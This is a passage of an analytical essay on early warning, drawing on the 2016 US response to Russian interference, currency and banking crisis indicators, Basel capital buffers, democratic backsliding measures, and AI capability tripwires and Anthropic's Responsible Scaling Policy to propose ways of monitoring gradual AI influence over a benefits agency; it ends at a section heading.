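Most senior officials in the Obama administration learned of the hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) from the *Washington Post* on 14 June 2016, according to the third volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Officials and intelligence agencies first took it for traditional espionage, since foreign governments had spied on presidential campaigns before. The White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, therefore thought it was a matter for the FBI and the campaigns. On 15 June, an online persona controlled by Russian military intelligence began publishing stolen documents. As late as mid-July, neither the intelligence agencies nor policymakers generally believed that Russia was running a campaign to influence the election. WikiLeaks published about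 20,000 DNC emails on 22 July. The White House changed its view only late that month, because of sensitive intelligence from CIA director John Brennan.

Like the Concept in Israel, the espionage explanation was a reasonable inference from past behaviour that made a new development look familiar. Officials had a precedent that could have raised doubts about it. In 2014, Russia had intercepted a telephone call between two American diplomats, and a recording appeared on YouTube a week later. Yet the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that hardly anyone in the administration had considered that Russia might use the Democrats' emails as a weapon.

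Ikani rates American analysis in the 2016 case a full success because the agencies detected the intrusions early and attributed them correctly. This seems too generous. The agencies knew who had broken in, but for months they misunderstood why, and policymakers most needed to know what Russia meant to do with the emails. A middling grade better fits the period up to late July.

The agencies' later analysis was stronger, except for one judgement. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found their December 2016 assessment defensible overall, but concluded that the CIA and FBI had been wrong to attach "high confidence" to the judgement that Vladimir Putin aspired to help Donald Trump win. That judgement depended on a single highly classified report. The CIA collected the report in July, but Brennan restricted access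 so tightly that most of the assessment's contributors and reviewers did not see it until 19 December.

### The cost of acting in 2016

The FBI's 2015 warning went to people too junior to act on it. In the summer of 2016, Brennan's went to a group so small that it left out many of the people who would have to prepare a response. The first meetings excluded the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, who joined only in early September. The senior White House official for Russia did not see the intelligence until after the election. Daniel's staff had been drafting possible responses, but their superiors told them to concentrate on defence and put the rest on hold. Brennan briefed eight congressional leaders one at a time between 11 August and 6 September, and nobody kept a formal record. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered the secrecy understandable but found that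 it had limited the administration's ability to respond.

Acting also carried political risks. President Obama was campaigning for Hillary Clinton, so a public warning that Russia was attacking her campaign could look like an attempt to help her. Trump was already calling the election rigged. Several officials worried that a warning would make voters doubt the result, which would do "the Russians' dirty work for them". Others feared that punishing Russia would provoke it into tampering with voter registration records. Officials also wanted to be certain before they publicly named Russia, and they did not do so until October.

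On 8 September, administration officials asked leaders of both parties for a joint statement about Russia. Some resisted, and accounts of the reason differ. Lisa Monaco, the president's homeland security adviser, thought Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, was suggesting that officials were letting others use the intelligence for partisan ends. Senator Richard Burr recalled McConnell asking whether a statement would help Russia by spreading doubt. The letter that congressional leaders sent to state election officials on 28 September did not mention Russia.

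The US government publicly accused Russia at about 3:30 p.m. on 7 October 2016. Half an hour later the *Washington Post* released a damaging recording of Trump, and about half an hour after that WikiLeaks began publishing emails from Clinton's campaign chairman. The accusation got much less attention than officials had expected.

The administration had privately delivered at least five warnings to Russia, including one from Obama to Putin in person. Senior officials believed the warnings had worked. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, said they had seen no sign of further hacking before the vote. But Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 malicious emails to election officials and organisations in Florida in the last days of the campaign, and the social media operation continued throughout. Five Republican senators on the committee wrote that they were baffled that the administration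 had not checked whether its warnings were having any effect. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, put more of the blame on the decision to withhold information from Congress's intelligence committees and on Republican leaders' refusal to acknowledge the interference.

The argument has continued through two changes of president. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has since accused Obama and his advisers of manufacturing the January 2017 assessment, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says ODNI's documents do not substantiate the allegation. ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026) reports that a Florida grand jury subpoenaed Brennan in September 2026. Officials deciding whether to issue the next such warning will know what happened to him. A warning about influence over a country's own institutions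 is likely to help one domestic faction and harm another, which is less often true of a warning about foreign tanks.

### Where the warnings broke down

Ikani grades two other cases, and together the three show how differently warnings can fail:

| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian interference, United States, 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
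| Covid-19, United Kingdom, 2020 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Annexation of Crimea, European Union, 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

Britain had ranked a pandemic among its gravest risks for years, but it had planned for influenza. A 2018 government risk assessment scored the impact of pandemic influenza at 5 out of 5 and that of new infectious diseases at only 3. Before Russia annexed Crimea, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers had warned their EU colleagues clearly about Russia for months, but many of those colleagues dismissed them as hawks. Their reputation had the same effect as the Concept had in Israel in 1973, because it let listeners explain away any new warning by who had given it.

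Ikani does not grade 1973, but on this scale it was mainly an analytical failure. The leaders' reluctance to pay for another mobilisation also contributed. One researcher assigned the grades afterwards from public records, and the disagreement over American analysis in 2016 suggests that another might assign some of them differently. The three dimensions are still useful because a failure on each one needs a different remedy. For example, collecting more evidence would not have helped the FBI agent who was talking to a help desk.

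### Writing down what would refute the assumption

Israeli analysts openly stated the assumption known as the Concept, and senior officers knew it well, so writing an assumption down is not enough to protect against it. Nobody had decided in advance which observations would count against the Concept, or assigned anyone to look for them.

Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's school of intelligence analysis, sets out a method that could fill this gap. The example is a friendly government that analysts believe is safe because its security forces are loyal. The analysts should first ask what else could decide the government's fate, such as public anger about the economy, and how loyalty itself might be eroding unseen, perhaps among junior officers. They should then name events that could trigger a collapse and list signs that the danger is rising or falling. One sign Davis suggests is the price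 of rice, which affects the mood of both the public and junior officers' families.

In the benefits agency, managers are most likely to explain indications away by assuming that officers read the files and would overrule a bad recommendation. Managers who believe this will take a falling overrule rate as good news. Where the agency records this assumption, it could also commit to withdrawing it if officers miss more than half of a set of planted errors. If that happens, managers would have to reassess the earlier indications without the assumption. It would also help to set a date when the assumption lapses unless someone has tested it, since the Concept was accurate when Israeli analysts adopted it and became wrong later.

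The agency should also ask how the feared outcome could happen without the condition everyone is watching for. Egypt found a way to fight without long-range bombers. Managers may feel safe because the law bars the AI system from deciding claims, even though its ranking of claims may already determine many decisions.

A year without any reported problems with the system is reassuring only if officers know where to report problems and someone has recently checked that reports get through. Otherwise the agency is in the same position as the Israeli leaders in 1973, who were reassured by listening devices that may not have been on.

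### Naming the person who must act

In 2015 the FBI knew which organisation to warn but not which person. An institution that wants warning of AI influence should settle this beforehand by naming, for each indicator, someone with the authority to carry out the response, and a deputy. The named person should acknowledge each warning in writing and record their decision, even if it is to do nothing. Warnings should also go to the people who would do the work. At the benefits agency, the director, the managers who schedule officers' time and the staff who can change the software should all receive them.

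Named recipients may still decline to act. Davis writes that intelligence agencies gave strategic warning of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that officials received and believed it, but that the government did not take protective measures to match. Some observers call this "inconvenient warning". Davis recommends involving policy officials from the start, including in choosing and monitoring the indicators, so that they recognise their own reasoning in an alarm when it comes. Officials could then shape the warning to suit their policy, and Davis concedes that this has happened, citing Vietnam in the 1960s. An institution could reduce this risk by letting its managers help choose the indicators and thresholds but having an outside team do the measuring.

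The recipient also needs a response ready to use. In 2016 officials had some sanctions and other measures available at short notice, but a fuller set took months to prepare, and they deliberately left it unfinished until after the election. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended keeping a range of responses ready and telling the public about a foreign influence campaign as soon as possible, even if the information is incomplete. Someone should measure the indicator again after the response, so that nobody assumes, as Rice did, that the problem has stopped.

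### Warning without a last-minute signal

Davis accepts that even the best intelligence services will miss some attacks, and concludes that strategic warning should aim to limit damage rather than predict events. Defenders can prepare for an attack without knowing when it will come. Dahl's emphasis is the opposite, but only Davis's approach is available for gradual AI influence, because there may be no attack to give tactical warning of. A plan that waits for a decisive last sign would be even more likely to fail than Israel's reliance on 48 hours' notice.

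The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen cases since the start of the Second World War, distinguishes sudden attacks from "tectonic transformation". This is a cumulative change over years or decades, such as an industrial revolution or the rise of a new power. People usually know what is driving the change but fail to grasp its scale, because it is spread across many places and no observer can monitor all of it. Often a single dramatic event makes the scale obvious. An institution might likewise discover only during a system failure that it can no longer make decisions without AI.

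The training aid recommends regular "stability audits", in which analysts re-examine their assumptions about a system that seems stable, and "premortems", in which they suppose their current view is wrong and work out why. Both could be done in an ordinary office. But they are prompts for thinking, and Dahl's evidence suggests that the general concerns they produce will not persuade a busy leader to act.

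Warnings about gradual influence can still be specific if they describe a present condition instead of a future event. "AI is gaining influence over the agency" is as vague as the warnings that Dahl found leaders ignored. "Officers in the northern office missed 14 of 20 planted errors in March" gives a place, a date and a number, and a director can respond to it that week.

The cry-wolf problem is also less serious for warnings of this kind. In the summer of 1973, nobody could settle whether the May alarm had been false, because that depended on what Sadat had intended. But if the benefits agency is warned that its officers have stopped catching errors, an outside team can decide a sample of claims again and find out within weeks whether the warning was right. If it was wrong, the agency can correct the indicator, and managers can use the team's findings, rather than just their memory of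 past alarms, to decide how far to trust the next one.

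## Measuring slow change in banking systems and democracies

Economists who study financial crises have an advantage over anyone watching for gradual AI influence because they can test indicators on dozens of past crises. After currency crises in Europe and Mexico in the early 1990s, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed using ordinary economic statistics as warning signs. They defined a currency crisis as a month in which a country's currency and its foreign reserves, taken together, fall far more sharply than usual. They set a threshold for each of 15 monthly statistics, such as exports, reserves and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices). A statistic that crosses its threshold signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

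The threshold is a percentile of each country's own history, so its value differs between countries. In an example from *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), the alarm sounds when a country's fall in reserves is among its worst tenth. In Thailand that meant a loss of about 9 percent in a year, in Korea 22 percent, and in Mexico nearly 50 percent. A loss of 25 percent would set off the alarm in Korea but not in Mexico, where reserves had often fluctuated more. Benefits offices also differ in their normal overrule rates, so it makes sense to compare each office with its own past.

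### Scoring an alarm

To score an indicator, economists sort every past month into one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (correct alarm) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (missed crisis) | D (correct silence) |

They then calculate the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)]

The ratio divides the share of quiet months in which the indicator gave a signal by the share of pre-crisis months in which it gave one. A useless indicator signals equally often in both and scores 1, and a lower score is better. The ratio is the inverse of the diagnostic value, so a score of 0.25 means that a signal is four times as likely before a crisis as at other times.

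The same calculation works for benefits offices. Suppose an outside team investigates 40 of them and finds that officers at 10 have stopped making their own decisions. A falling overrule rate had already set off an alarm at 6 of those 10 offices, and at 6 of the other 30. The ratio of the false alarm rate to the detection rate is (6/30)/(6/10), or 0.33, and its inverse is the diagnostic value, 3. Half of the alarms were still false, because there were three times as many healthy offices. The estimate is also fragile, since the diagnostic value would have been 2 if the alarm had caught 4 of the 10 offices instead of 6.

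An indicator with a good ratio can still miss many crises. When Edison ranked indicators by this ratio, the real exchange rate came first, but it came fifteenth when she ranked them by the share of crises they had signalled at least once in advance. It had signalled month after month before some crises and not at all before many others. Export growth had a worse ratio but gave at least one signal before 72 percent of the crises for which there were data. An institution that kept only the indicator with the best ratio could miss some of the ways trouble develops.

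### The Asian crisis as a test

Finding indicators that fit past crises is easier than predicting the next one. When Thailand devalued its currency in July 1997 and the crisis spread across East Asia, economists could test models they had built beforehand. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) examined how well three of these models would have worked for someone using them in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts. The signals method did best, in a version that combined the indicators into an estimated probability of crisis and gave more weight to those with lower noise-to-signal ratios.

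Berg and Pattillo tried two settings for the alarm, one at an estimated probability of 25 percent and one at 50 percent. Each observation is one country in one month:

| | Alarm above 25 percent | Alarm above 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms (A) | 31 | 5 |
| False alarms (B) | 52 | 1 |
| Missed (C) | 91 | 117 |
| Correct silence (D) | 286 | 337 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.61 | 0.07 |

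At the lower setting, 63 percent of the alarms were false, and there was no alarm in three-quarters of the pre-crisis months. An alarm raised the chance of a crisis from about 27 percent to 37 percent. Berg and Pattillo found this better than guessing, but the 460 observations are weaker evidence than they appear, because a single crisis can account for up to 24 of them.

The higher setting has a far better ratio, but it gave no signal in 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months. Choosing a threshold by the ratio alone can therefore produce an alarm that almost never sounds. The right setting depends on the consequences of a false alarm. An agency can tolerate an alarm that is wrong more often than right if the response is to give officers more time on a sample of files, but it needs better evidence to shut the system down.

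Berg and Pattillo suggest several reasons why such models do worse on new crises. There were few past crises and many candidate statistics, so some of the statistics were bound to fit by luck. Many economists blamed the Asian crises on poor bank supervision and corporate governance, which the monthly statistics did not measure. Governments may also respond to a published indicator, and if they avert the crisis, the signal is recorded in the four-cell table as a false alarm. The original results were also hard to reproduce. Berg and Pattillo found eight of the indicators informative, while Kaminsky and her colleagues had found twelve.

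Banking crises were harder to predict than currency crises in *Early Warning System* by Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), which covered 87 currency crises but only 29 banking crises. The real exchange rate was the best monthly indicator for both, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22 for currency crises and 0.35 for banking crises. After it signalled, a currency crisis followed 62 percent of the time and a banking crisis 24 percent of the time. They attribute the weaker results for banking crises partly to the small sample and partly to the difficulty of deciding when a troubled banking system is in crisis.

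Thresholds for AI influence over a whole society are not based on such a record, and neither are many of the thresholds that developers set for dangerous AI capabilities. They are guesses, even when they look precise. An agency with many offices can at least treat its first thresholds as provisional and reset them as inspectors' findings arrive.

Reinhart and colleagues also report a study of individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, in which one of the most official measures was among the least informative about coming trouble. Regulators require banks to hold enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, for the risks they take. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets had a noise-to-signal ratio of 2.86 and caught only 7 percent of cases of trouble at a bank. The gap between the interest rates a bank charged and paid had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28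 and caught 73 percent. This is probably because a weak bank can make its capital look healthy by being slow to admit that loans have gone bad, but cannot easily hide the rates it offers to customers. The benefits agency's equivalent of the capital ratio may be the share of letters that carry an officer's signature, which will be 100 percent whether or not anyone has read the file.

### A response that grows with the risk

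Bank regulators later adopted a slow-moving indicator and attached a response to it. Under Basel III, the international banking rules drawn up after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, national authorities can make banks build up extra capital during a lending boom and use it when the boom ends. This extra layer is the countercyclical capital buffer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) ties it to the debts of households and firms, measured against the size of the economy:

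credit gap = (credit ÷ GDP × 100) − long-term trend

If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the suggested buffer is zero. If it is above 10, the buffer is 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 4 points gives a buffer of about 0.6 percent, and a gap of 6 gives 1.25 percent. The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by studying past banking crises, so this response also depends on a historical record.

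Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, because raising capital takes time, but a reduction takes effect immediately so that they can keep lending in a crisis. Authorities are expected to review the evidence at least every quarter to reduce the risk that the buffer is in place too late. Its main purpose is to have protection ready whenever trouble comes, and slowing the boom would be a side benefit.

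A graded response suits a slow variable because a small error in measurement causes only a small error in the response. If the true gap is 6 points and an authority measures it as 7, the buffer will be about 1.6 percent instead of 1.25 percent. With a tripwire at 6.5, the same error would trigger a full response when none was due. A graded response also starts early, while the evidence is still ambiguous and the buffer costs banks little.

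The benefits agency could similarly vary the share of files that officers must decide before they see the system's recommendation. The share could be zero while officers miss fewer than 20 percent of planted errors, then rise steadily to a quarter when they miss 60 percent or more. At 40 percent, officers would decide an eighth of the files unaided. Some decisions, such as whether to renew a supplier's contract, cannot be adjusted by degrees and still need a threshold.

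The committee rejected bank losses as a guide to the build-up because losses are low in any boom, whether mild or dangerous. An absence of scandals at the benefits agency would be uninformative for the same reason. The committee also counted credit from every source, since banks can suffer from a lending boom that others have financed, and a narrow measure would encourage lenders to move business outside it. Similarly, an agency that monitored only its official AI system would miss the officer who asks a chatbot for advice and the contractor who uses AI to write medical reports.

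### Judging the trend before the future is known

The credit gap depends on the trend, which nobody can observe directly. The Basel method estimates it with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool that looks for a line close to the data but without sharp bends. It chooses the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

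The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for bends in the trend. The committee uses 400,000, which gives a very smooth trend. The trend is hard to estimate at the end of the series, where the authority has to act. If credit has risen quickly for three years, the filter cannot distinguish a temporary boom from the start of a new trend. Data from later years will help settle the question, and today's estimate will then change.

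In the United States, estimates of the credit-to-GDP gap changed greatly as later data arrived. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, calculated the gap for each quarter from 1980 to 2010 using only the data up to that quarter, then compared it with the gap calculated from the full series. With the Basel settings, the early estimate had the wrong sign 27 percent of the time. When the early estimate fell in the top tenth of readings, the final estimate did so only 40 percent of the time. Almost all of the difference between the estimates came from changes in the estimated trend, not from corrections to the credit or GDP figures.

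The early estimates were mostly too high. They averaged about 2.5 points, enough to switch on the buffer, while the final estimates averaged about zero. The early estimates seldom missed a large gap, flagging 91 percent of the quarters that the final estimates put in the top tenth, but they often reported a large gap that later disappeared. Edge and Meisenzahl looked at the effect of acting on two such readings, in late 2001 and mid-2003. They estimated that a 2 percent buffer imposed in late 2001, as the country was coming out of a recession, could have reduced lending by $45 billion to $141 billion.

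A graded response cannot absorb errors this large. The typical revision was about 5.4 points, two-thirds of the distance between the lower and upper thresholds, and would change the buffer by about 1.7 percentage points out of a possible 2.5.

Defenders of the gap reply that it is meant to warn of crises, so it should be judged by whether they follow. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* calls it a robust single indicator across many countries and crises, though it accepts that many of the criticisms have merit. Giese found that the gap signalled past British crises in advance and that Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism did not seem important in the British case. The defenders' point is fair, because an inaccurate estimate can still be a useful warning. Even the "false" reading of mid-2003 came about four years before a severe American banking crisis, so it would count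 as correct if the test allowed five years instead of 24 months.

The Basel Committee told authorities to use judgement and explain their decisions, because the formula does not work well everywhere. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities setting the buffer since 2014 have followed neither the credit gap nor the other variables that a European risk board recommended. Judgement lets officials correct a misleading reading, but it also lets them explain away an unwelcome one, as Israeli analysts did in 1973.

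Measuring credit against a moving trend can also hide steady growth. If credit had always grown by the same number of points each year, the trend would match it exactly and the gap would stay at zero, however large the debt became. This is partly intended, since financial systems tend to deepen as economies develop. To detect gradual AI influence, the benefits agency would need a fixed baseline, preferably from before it introduced the system.

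### Counting and judging democratic decline

Financial researchers can agree that a currency has collapsed, but researchers who study democratic backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions by those in power, disagree about whether there has been much of it worldwide.

The most widely used evidence comes from experts. The research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) asks specialists on each country questions such as whether an election was free and fair, which they answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4. Five to ten specialists usually answer each question about a country. At Freedom House, an American organisation, analysts meet and agree on scores. In 2023 V-Dem reported that the level of democracy the average person lives under had fallen to where it was in 1986.

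Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether the decline also appears in facts that require little judgement. They looked mainly at elections, reasoning that leaders who ban rivals or control the media usually do so to stay in power. If such leaders were succeeding more often, governments should be losing fewer elections. They found:

- The rate at which ruling parties lost elections had been roughly flat since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen.
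- Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time.
- The number of journalists in jail for their work had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

An index combining most of their measures, but not the figures on journalists, was near its record high in 2020.

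Little and Meng offer two explanations for the difference between the counts and the experts' scores. One is that the experts' standards have changed. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for differences in strictness between experts, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same. News coverage of backsliding has grown rapidly, and experts who read more about it may judge the same behaviour more harshly. Little and Meng cite work by Christopher Fariss, who argued that human-rights ratings became harsher because monitors got better at finding abuses.

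The other explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice and simple counts miss. Little and Meng accept this is possible but doubt that it explains the whole difference, because successful manipulation, however subtle, should still help leaders win elections. They conclude that the evidence for global decline is too weak to justify the alarm, but they do not call the decline a myth, and they accept that countries such as Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic.

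### The replies

*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a reply by V-Dem researchers, presents the problem as a trade-off between covering the whole of democracy and limiting the risk of bias. Counts of election results are hard to bias, but they cover only part of democracy. A government can intimidate broadcasters, harass charities and pack the courts for years before this affects an election result, and some of these actions matter even if they never affect one. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), Gorokhovskaia of Freedom House disputed the suggestion that a mainly American group of experts was projecting worries about the United States onto other countries.

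A third group, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. The group included one of the designers of V-Dem's statistical model. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* uses observable facts to predict the expert indices' scores, which removes much of the room for changes in the experts' mood to affect the results. It reports some backsliding, but starting later and less pronounced than some of the indices had suggested. The average level of democracy had either stayed the same or declined modestly. Freedom House's scores fitted the observable facts particularly badly in recent years.

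Part of the dispute is about whether to weight countries by population. V-Dem's headline claim concerns the average person, so India counts for far more than Iceland. If every country counts equally, the decline in V-Dem's scores is much smaller. Little and Meng's index also falls after about 2018 when weighted by population, though the result depends heavily on India and China. A benefits agency has to make the same choice between counting offices equally and weighting them by claimants. If its largest office stops making its own decisions, most offices may still be making theirs while most claimants no longer get a human decision.

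*What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng 2024), a reply to critics, says that everyone in the debate agrees at least some countries are backsliding. The disagreement about the global average is hard to settle because there is no third measure that both sides accept as true. On the evidence so far, a modest average decline, with much steeper declines in particular countries, seems more likely than either a collapse or no change.

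### How counts and judgements go wrong

The weakest step in Little and Meng's argument is inferring manipulation from election results. How often governments lose depends on how much voters want to remove them as well as on how fair the elections are. Suppose that fair elections would have removed 40 percent of governments in one decade and 60 percent in the next, because later governments were less popular. If manipulation in the second decade saved a third of the governments that would have lost, an accurate count would show 40 percent losing in both decades and miss the manipulation. Little and Meng raise this possibility and say that they know of no evidence about it.

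The overrule rate at the benefits agency can mislead in the same way even when steady. If a software update doubles the system's errors while tired officers become half as likely to catch them, the rate will stay the same. A test with planted errors would show that officers are catching a smaller share.

Expert inspectors who visit the agency's offices can notice things that don't show up in counts, such as an officer who reads every file but has learned that disagreement annoys the manager. But the inspectors' standards may drift. After a year of news stories about AI taking over decisions, they may rate an unchanged office more harshly, or they may get used to automation and rate it more leniently. The agency could detect this by asking inspectors to rescore some old case files each year, with the dates removed. If the scores change, the inspectors' standards have changed.

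Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to the competing measures of backsliding, describes another kind of evidence, records of individual events such as the closure of a newspaper or a court ruling against the government. These records show how decline and resistance unfold, but they are hard to combine into a score for comparing countries. Counts, inspectors' ratings and event records are worth keeping separate because they have different weaknesses. If the agency averaged a steady overrule rate with worsening inspectors' reports, the result would be mildly worrying and would hide the disagreement between the two measures, which is the best clue about where to look next.

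### Harm that lies in the combination

Even a complete set of accurate measures can fail if each one is judged separately. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton constitutional law scholar who has written extensively about Hungary, made this argument against governance checklists in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013). A "Frankenstate" is an abusive system assembled from parts that work acceptably in other democracies. Someone reviewing its laws with a checklist may find each one normal, and the government can defend any of them by naming a respectable country with a similar one.

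Hungary after 2010 is her main example. The governing party, Fidesz, made changes that resembled rules in other democracies. It enlarged the constitutional court from 11 judges to 15, the same number as Italy's. It changed how parliament nominates those judges, and politicians choose them in many countries. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, and most countries make judges retire at some age. It also redrew electoral districts and ended second-round voting, which Britain does not have either. Together, these changes let Fidesz fill the courts that might have checked it and made its majority easier to keep. In 2014, Fidesz and its ally won about 45 percent of the party-list vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution.

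If Scheppele is right, a standard list of indicators is also of limited use across countries, because their vulnerabilities differ. In *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, she writes that single-chamber parliamentary systems such as Hungary's and Israel's are especially vulnerable to attacks on their courts, while countries with first-past-the-post elections, such as Britain and the United States, are more exposed to minority rule.

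The benefits agency's ranking of claims, one-click approval and written justifications could each pass a checklist too, since many well-run offices use similar tools. To see their combined effect, an inspector would have to follow a sample of claims from arrival to decision and ask where an officer could realistically have changed the result.

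## AI capability tripwires and the record of Anthropic's policy

Since 2023, several AI developers have tried to decide how to respond to a danger before it exists. Their main tool is the if-then commitment, a promise to have specific safeguards in place if an AI model has a specific capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it. The capability that triggers the promise is called the tripwire. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that users cannot easily get that help from it.

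### The case for deciding early

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it the next year in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents it partly as a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can support the same commitment, because the doubters expect it to require little beyond the testing. It also helps companies plan, since one that expects to reach a tripwire in two years can work out what security staff it needs to hire now. If companies may release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they also have a reason to compete on safeguards, which Karnofsky calls a "race to the top".

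A tripwire also sets the response in advance, while nobody has much to lose from it. A developer with a finished model and a rival about to launch is in much the same position as American officials in 2016, when every response to Russian interference had political drawbacks. If the developer made a public promise two years earlier, its employees and outsiders can hold it to that promise.

The first companies to publish tripwires did not explain how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria. The capability should have a plausible path to harming society. It should require safeguards that are hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. Without those safeguards, it should carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10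 billion. Its description should be precise enough to guide the design of a test. It should also be a capability that might arrive fairly soon. The damage criterion excludes some familiar worries, such as AI making fraud easier, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

Karnofsky suggests six capabilities that might meet these criteria:

- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon
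- helping a state with moderate resources to develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious software flaws
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for each person persuaded
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it.

Karnofsky pairs tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that someone could realistically run within a year or so. In the weapons test, people without expertise would use the AI model to attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, and a control group would attempt them without it. In the persuasion test, campaign experts would design an AI-based strategy and compare its cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing. A model that passes a limit eval might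 still fail in the real world, but no harder test would be available, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

Most actual tests are much easier, such as answering questions about biology, and they are informative mainly when a model fails. Suppose evaluators see a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and the model would pass the easy test 99 percent of the time if it has the capability and 90 percent of the time if it doesn't. A failure would lower their estimate to about 4 percent, but a pass would raise it only to about 32 percent. Results can also understate a model's ability, because it may do better later with better tools or instructions, or overstate it, because the model may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are due when a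 model comes near the tripwire.

### Capability and risk

These tripwires are capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. A risk threshold is based on how much harm is likely, which also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well society has prepared. Developers use capability as a stand-in for risk because it is easier to test.

The case for safeguards can change while a model's capabilities stay the same because, as Karnofsky puts it, "No AI risk is only about AI". His underlying standard is that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model creates a 1 percent chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Safeguards that halve the chance save $500 million a year, so they are worth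 buying for $300 million a year. If governments then restrict the materials an attacker would need and cut the original chance to 0.1 percent, the same safeguards save only $50 million a year and are no longer worth that price, though a capability test would give the same result as before.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-3 was designed mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what those models would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach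 the next level before that level's safeguards were ready.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's results when it published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It believes the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, especially classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks.

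This account comes from Anthropic itself, and governments were discussing similar ideas in late 2023, so the company's example may not have been the only reason others followed. The safeguards are stronger evidence because Anthropic had named a condition and a response in advance, and it carried out the response when the condition seemed close.

Anthropic was much less successful at using the policy to persuade other companies and governments. It had hoped that they would act on the evidence when a model reached an important threshold, but the evidence fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial, much like one of Karnofsky's limit evals,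 and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic could act on a suspicion because it bore the burden of its own safeguards. It needed something closer to proof to ask competitors and governments to accept similar burdens, just as President Kennedy needed such evidence over the missiles in Cuba. Governments also moved slowly. Anthropic writes that the political climate shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.

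The higher safety levels posed a further problem because they might have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by the most capable states. The company cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes that standard of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

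### What version 3.0 changed

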